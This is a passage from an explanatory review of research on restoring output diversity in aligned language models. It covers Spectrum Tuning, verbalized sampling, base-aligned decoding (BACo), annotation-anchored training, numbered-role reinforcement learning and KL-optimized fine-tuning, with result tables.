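| Different valid answers out of 100 | Base | Aligned | After Spectrum Tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
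| Description of the task only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

With only a description, the base models did worst because fewer than a fifth of their answers were valid. With three examples, they gave many more valid answers and took a clear lead. More than 70 per cent of the aligned models' answers were valid in every setting, but these models kept repeating themselves.

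Spectrum Tuning fine-tunes a model on sets of answers from the same source, such as many poems in one format or one person's survey responses. The answers appear in random order after a short description, and the model learns to predict each one from the description and the answers before it. Any of the answers could come first, so the model predicts best when it spreads its probability over everything that fits the description. Adjusting those predictions as more answers appear improves them further. Because the training data is deliberately varied, a model that put most of its probability on one answer would predict it badly.

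Most of the experiments applied this method to base models. One variation applied it to the aligned models instead, and their count with only a description rose from 11.7 to 33.4, close to the 36.7 in the table. The test tasks came from sources that weren't in the training data, so the models probably didn't just memorise new answers. Alignment training seems to have made many valid answers unlikely without erasing them.

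On general benchmarks, the models this method produces are about as capable as base models and mostly worse than ordinary aligned ones. They also often miss precise requirements such as "In five words". People judged the Gemma version's answers to two sets of open-ended chat prompts. On one set it produced more distinct usable answers than either the base or the aligned model, but on the other it did no better than the base model prompted with a few examples.

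### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of lost variety, also suggested a remedy that needs no training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. They report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety. They also tested it on simulated dialogue, open-ended questions and the generation of training data, and found that more capable models tended to benefit more.

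One likely reason asking for a list works is that it has a different default from asking for a single answer. The most conventional reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is the joke the model tells most often, but a conventional list of five jokes contains five different ones, since hardly anyone would write the same joke five times. West and Potts found something similar with numbers, where aligned models repeated 7 across separate conversations but varied their choices well within a single sequence.

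If that is the reason, the probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers. It used simple questions and scored each list by how much of the range of possible answers it covered. The figures here are for lists of up to 50 answers.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request for many answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
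| The same request, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% |

The plain request did at least as well as the original prompt in every case with more than one answer, so for questions like these, asking for a list probably matters more than asking for probabilities. But the paper also tested the original prompt's format without probabilities, which scored slightly lower (72.0 and 68.1 per cent), so asking for probabilities may help with some wordings and not others. The test is also weak evidence about stories or poems, which have no fixed range of answers to cover.

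Asking an aligned model for several answers restores only some of the lost variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of various sizes write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much the stories varied in eight respects, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. Asking an aligned model for several stories in one context increased the variety, as did asking it to brainstorm ideas first, but neither matched the base model's variety.

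These results show that some of the variety lost in training returns when the request changes, which qualifies Karouzos and colleagues' claim that it can't be restored when the model is used. They based that claim on suppressing the model's visible reasoning. If a different request can produce the thief, the aligned model can still write about thieves, and the prior affects which image it picks. The variety that no prompt has recovered is harder to explain. A better prompt might recover it, or training may have changed the model more deeply.

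### Letting the base model choose some of the words

Another remedy is to generate text with both a base model, whose answers are more varied, and its aligned version, whose answers are of higher quality. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, first measured these differences. They sampled ten answers to each of a set of open-ended requests. The Llama-3-8B base model's answers fell into an average of 8.1 groups with different meanings, compared with 2.6 for the aligned version. However, a reward model scored the base model's answers at only 1.3, compared with 7.6 for the aligned version's.

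Their method, BACo, chooses which of the two models writes each word. Under one rule, the base model writes the word if the probability of its most likely next token is below a chosen threshold, meaning that many continuations are plausible. Otherwise the aligned model writes it. Another rule assigns punctuation, formatting and function words such as "and" or "if" to the aligned model, on the grounds that these keep the style consistent. Combining both kinds of rule gave the best results.

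This can work because the two models agree most of the time. Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a base model would have made the same choice for 77.7 per cent of the tokens in a good response. If a user asks for a summer destination in the United States, both models may begin the sentence the same way and differ mainly at the name of the place. If the base model picks an unusual place, the aligned model can then describe it well.

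Wang and colleagues tested BACo on instructions, conversations and creative writing with two pairs of models. The best combination of rules improved a joint measure of diversity and quality by 21.3 per cent over the strongest alternatives that don't involve further training, and human judges also supported the result. There is still a trade-off, because raising the threshold lets the base model choose more of the words, which increases diversity but lowers quality. The user has to decide how much quality to give up. The base model has also had no safety training, which could matter if it picks the words at a sensitive point.

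The method requires access to both models, so outsiders can't use it on closed models that have no public base version. It is still quite informative about priors. If changing the words at a limited number of uncertain points restores variety, much of the prior's effect must occur at those points. The aligned model can evidently continue a less usual answer once something else has started it.

### Protecting the choice of content

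Springer and colleagues use training to separate what an answer is about from how the model writes it. They describe an aligned model's answers with a formula that has one part for each:

P(y | x) = the sum over z of R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

Here x is the request, y is the answer, and z is a short description of the answer's content, such as its topic and the people in it. R is the probability of choosing that content, and Q is the probability of writing y given that content. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both R and Q. If the fine-tuning data covers a narrow range of content, the model learns that narrow range along with the helpful style.

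Their remedy, annotation-anchored training, preserves the R learned in pretraining and lets fine-tuning change only Q. During pretraining, each document is preceded by a short annotation that lists details such as its topic, domain and the names in it. The model learns to write an annotation and then a matching document. The annotations remain during fine-tuning, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so nothing directly teaches it to prefer the narrow content of the fine-tuning data. When the finished model receives a request, it writes an annotation and then an answer that matches it.

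In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85 per cent of the gap in story variety between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Protecting the choice of content was enough to restore most of the lost variety, which suggests that most of the loss came from that choice. The measure may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because it scores stories on features such as names and genre, which are similar to what the annotations describe.

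The paper also found that the loss of variety is greater in larger models. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger aligned models wrote less varied ones. Adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. A likely explanation is that larger models fit the fine-tuning data more closely, including its narrow range of content.

Springer and colleagues say that their models match the quality of ordinary fine-tuning. The main extra work is in pretraining, where a developer has to annotate the documents and train a new model on them, so the method can't repair an existing model. The paper concentrates on supervised fine-tuning, so it's unclear how well the protection would survive later preference optimisation.

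### Teaching a model to vary on request

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains an existing aligned model to give different answers in different numbered roles. The system prompt is only "You are role 1", and so on up to "You are role 6", with no description of the roles. During reinforcement learning, the model answers the same request in all six roles. Each answer earns a reward for quality and another for how far its meaning is from the most similar of the other five. An answer below a quality threshold gets no reward for being different, because otherwise the model could score well by writing nonsense.

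When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave about 18 different shades before training and 40 after. Part of the gain might have come from the role numbers themselves, so the researchers also gave them to the untrained model. The trained model's semantic variety was 77 per cent higher than that of the untrained model with role numbers.

The effect on quality depended on the task. The table compares Qwen3-8B before and after training, with its visible reasoning off or on. The model was tested on a set of creative requests (NoveltyBench) and two tests of scientific ideas. Variety means semantic variety, and quality is each test's own score.

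| Test | Reasoning | Variety before | Variety after | Quality before | Quality after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NoveltyBench | off | 0.22 | 0.47 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| NoveltyBench | on | 0.26 | 0.80 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Hypotheses (HypoBench) | off | 0.14 | 0.55 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| Hypotheses (HypoBench) | on | 0.16 | 0.88 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| Research proposals (PreScience) | off | 0.16 | 0.18 | 4.25 | 3.96 |
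| Research proposals (PreScience) | on | 0.14 | 0.19 | 3.79 | 3.68 |

Quality fell in five of the six comparisons, most for creative requests with reasoning on. A variety of 0.80 means the answers had almost nothing in common, which is suspicious for answers to the same request.

In one of the paper's own examples, the original model was asked six times for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, and it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The six roles named five other books as well, but four of those had "night" in the title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. This is only one example, but the training seems to have replaced the habit of naming one book with a new habit of choosing titles that contain "night".

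If the system prompt doesn't mention a role, the model is meant to behave as it normally would. So this remedy largely leaves the prior in place and teaches the model an instruction that overrides it. *PRISM* (2026), a training method unrelated to the dataset of contested questions with the same name, also aims to let users ask for variety. The paper reports that this helped preserve variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a model that keeps trying the same solution has little to learn from.

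### Training towards a chosen distribution

Someone who asks for many stories about nurses may want a specific mix rather than more variety, such as half about men or the same proportion as in the real workforce. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models could meet such targets for gender, race and sentiment across 39 occupations. They sampled 100 answers per occupation and measured how far the shares were from the target.

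Stating the target in the prompt mostly failed. Qwen2.5-7B missed the target by an average of 27 percentage points when the prompt didn't state it and by 31 points when it did. This kind of instruction is hard to follow because the model writes each answer without seeing the other 99, so it would have to choose at random with the right odds. West and Potts's request for a random number poses the same problem.

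Ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the right proportions reduced the average error to 14 points, but ordinary DPO increased it to 33. When the target was an even split between men and women, all four models trained with DPO missed it by 50 points, which means they always gave the same gender for a given occupation.

The researchers' own method adds a special token for each option, such as men or women. One part of the training adjusts the probabilities of these tokens towards the target, and another teaches the model to write text that matches whichever token it generates. The average error fell to 9 points. General ability dropped slightly, from 67.6 to 65.2 per cent on a test of instruction following, with smaller changes on the other benchmarks.

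Unlike the numbered roles, this training changes the default itself. But it worked much less well in stories about a day in the life of someone in a given job. When the target was an even gender split in US occupations, Qwen2.5-7B missed it by 38 points both before and after training. The error for the stories' sentiment did fall, from 42 to 32 points. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues suggest that the model's associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer. They tested no base models, so these associations could come from pretraining, alignment training or both.

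Their explanation is a little surprising, because a story usually settles a character's gender with the first name or pronoun. The model may instead have produced the special token in the right proportions but then written stories that didn't match it. The researchers checked this for short answers and found that the token predicted the gender almost perfectly. Running the same check on the stories would show whether the old default reappears when the model picks the token or only once it starts to write.
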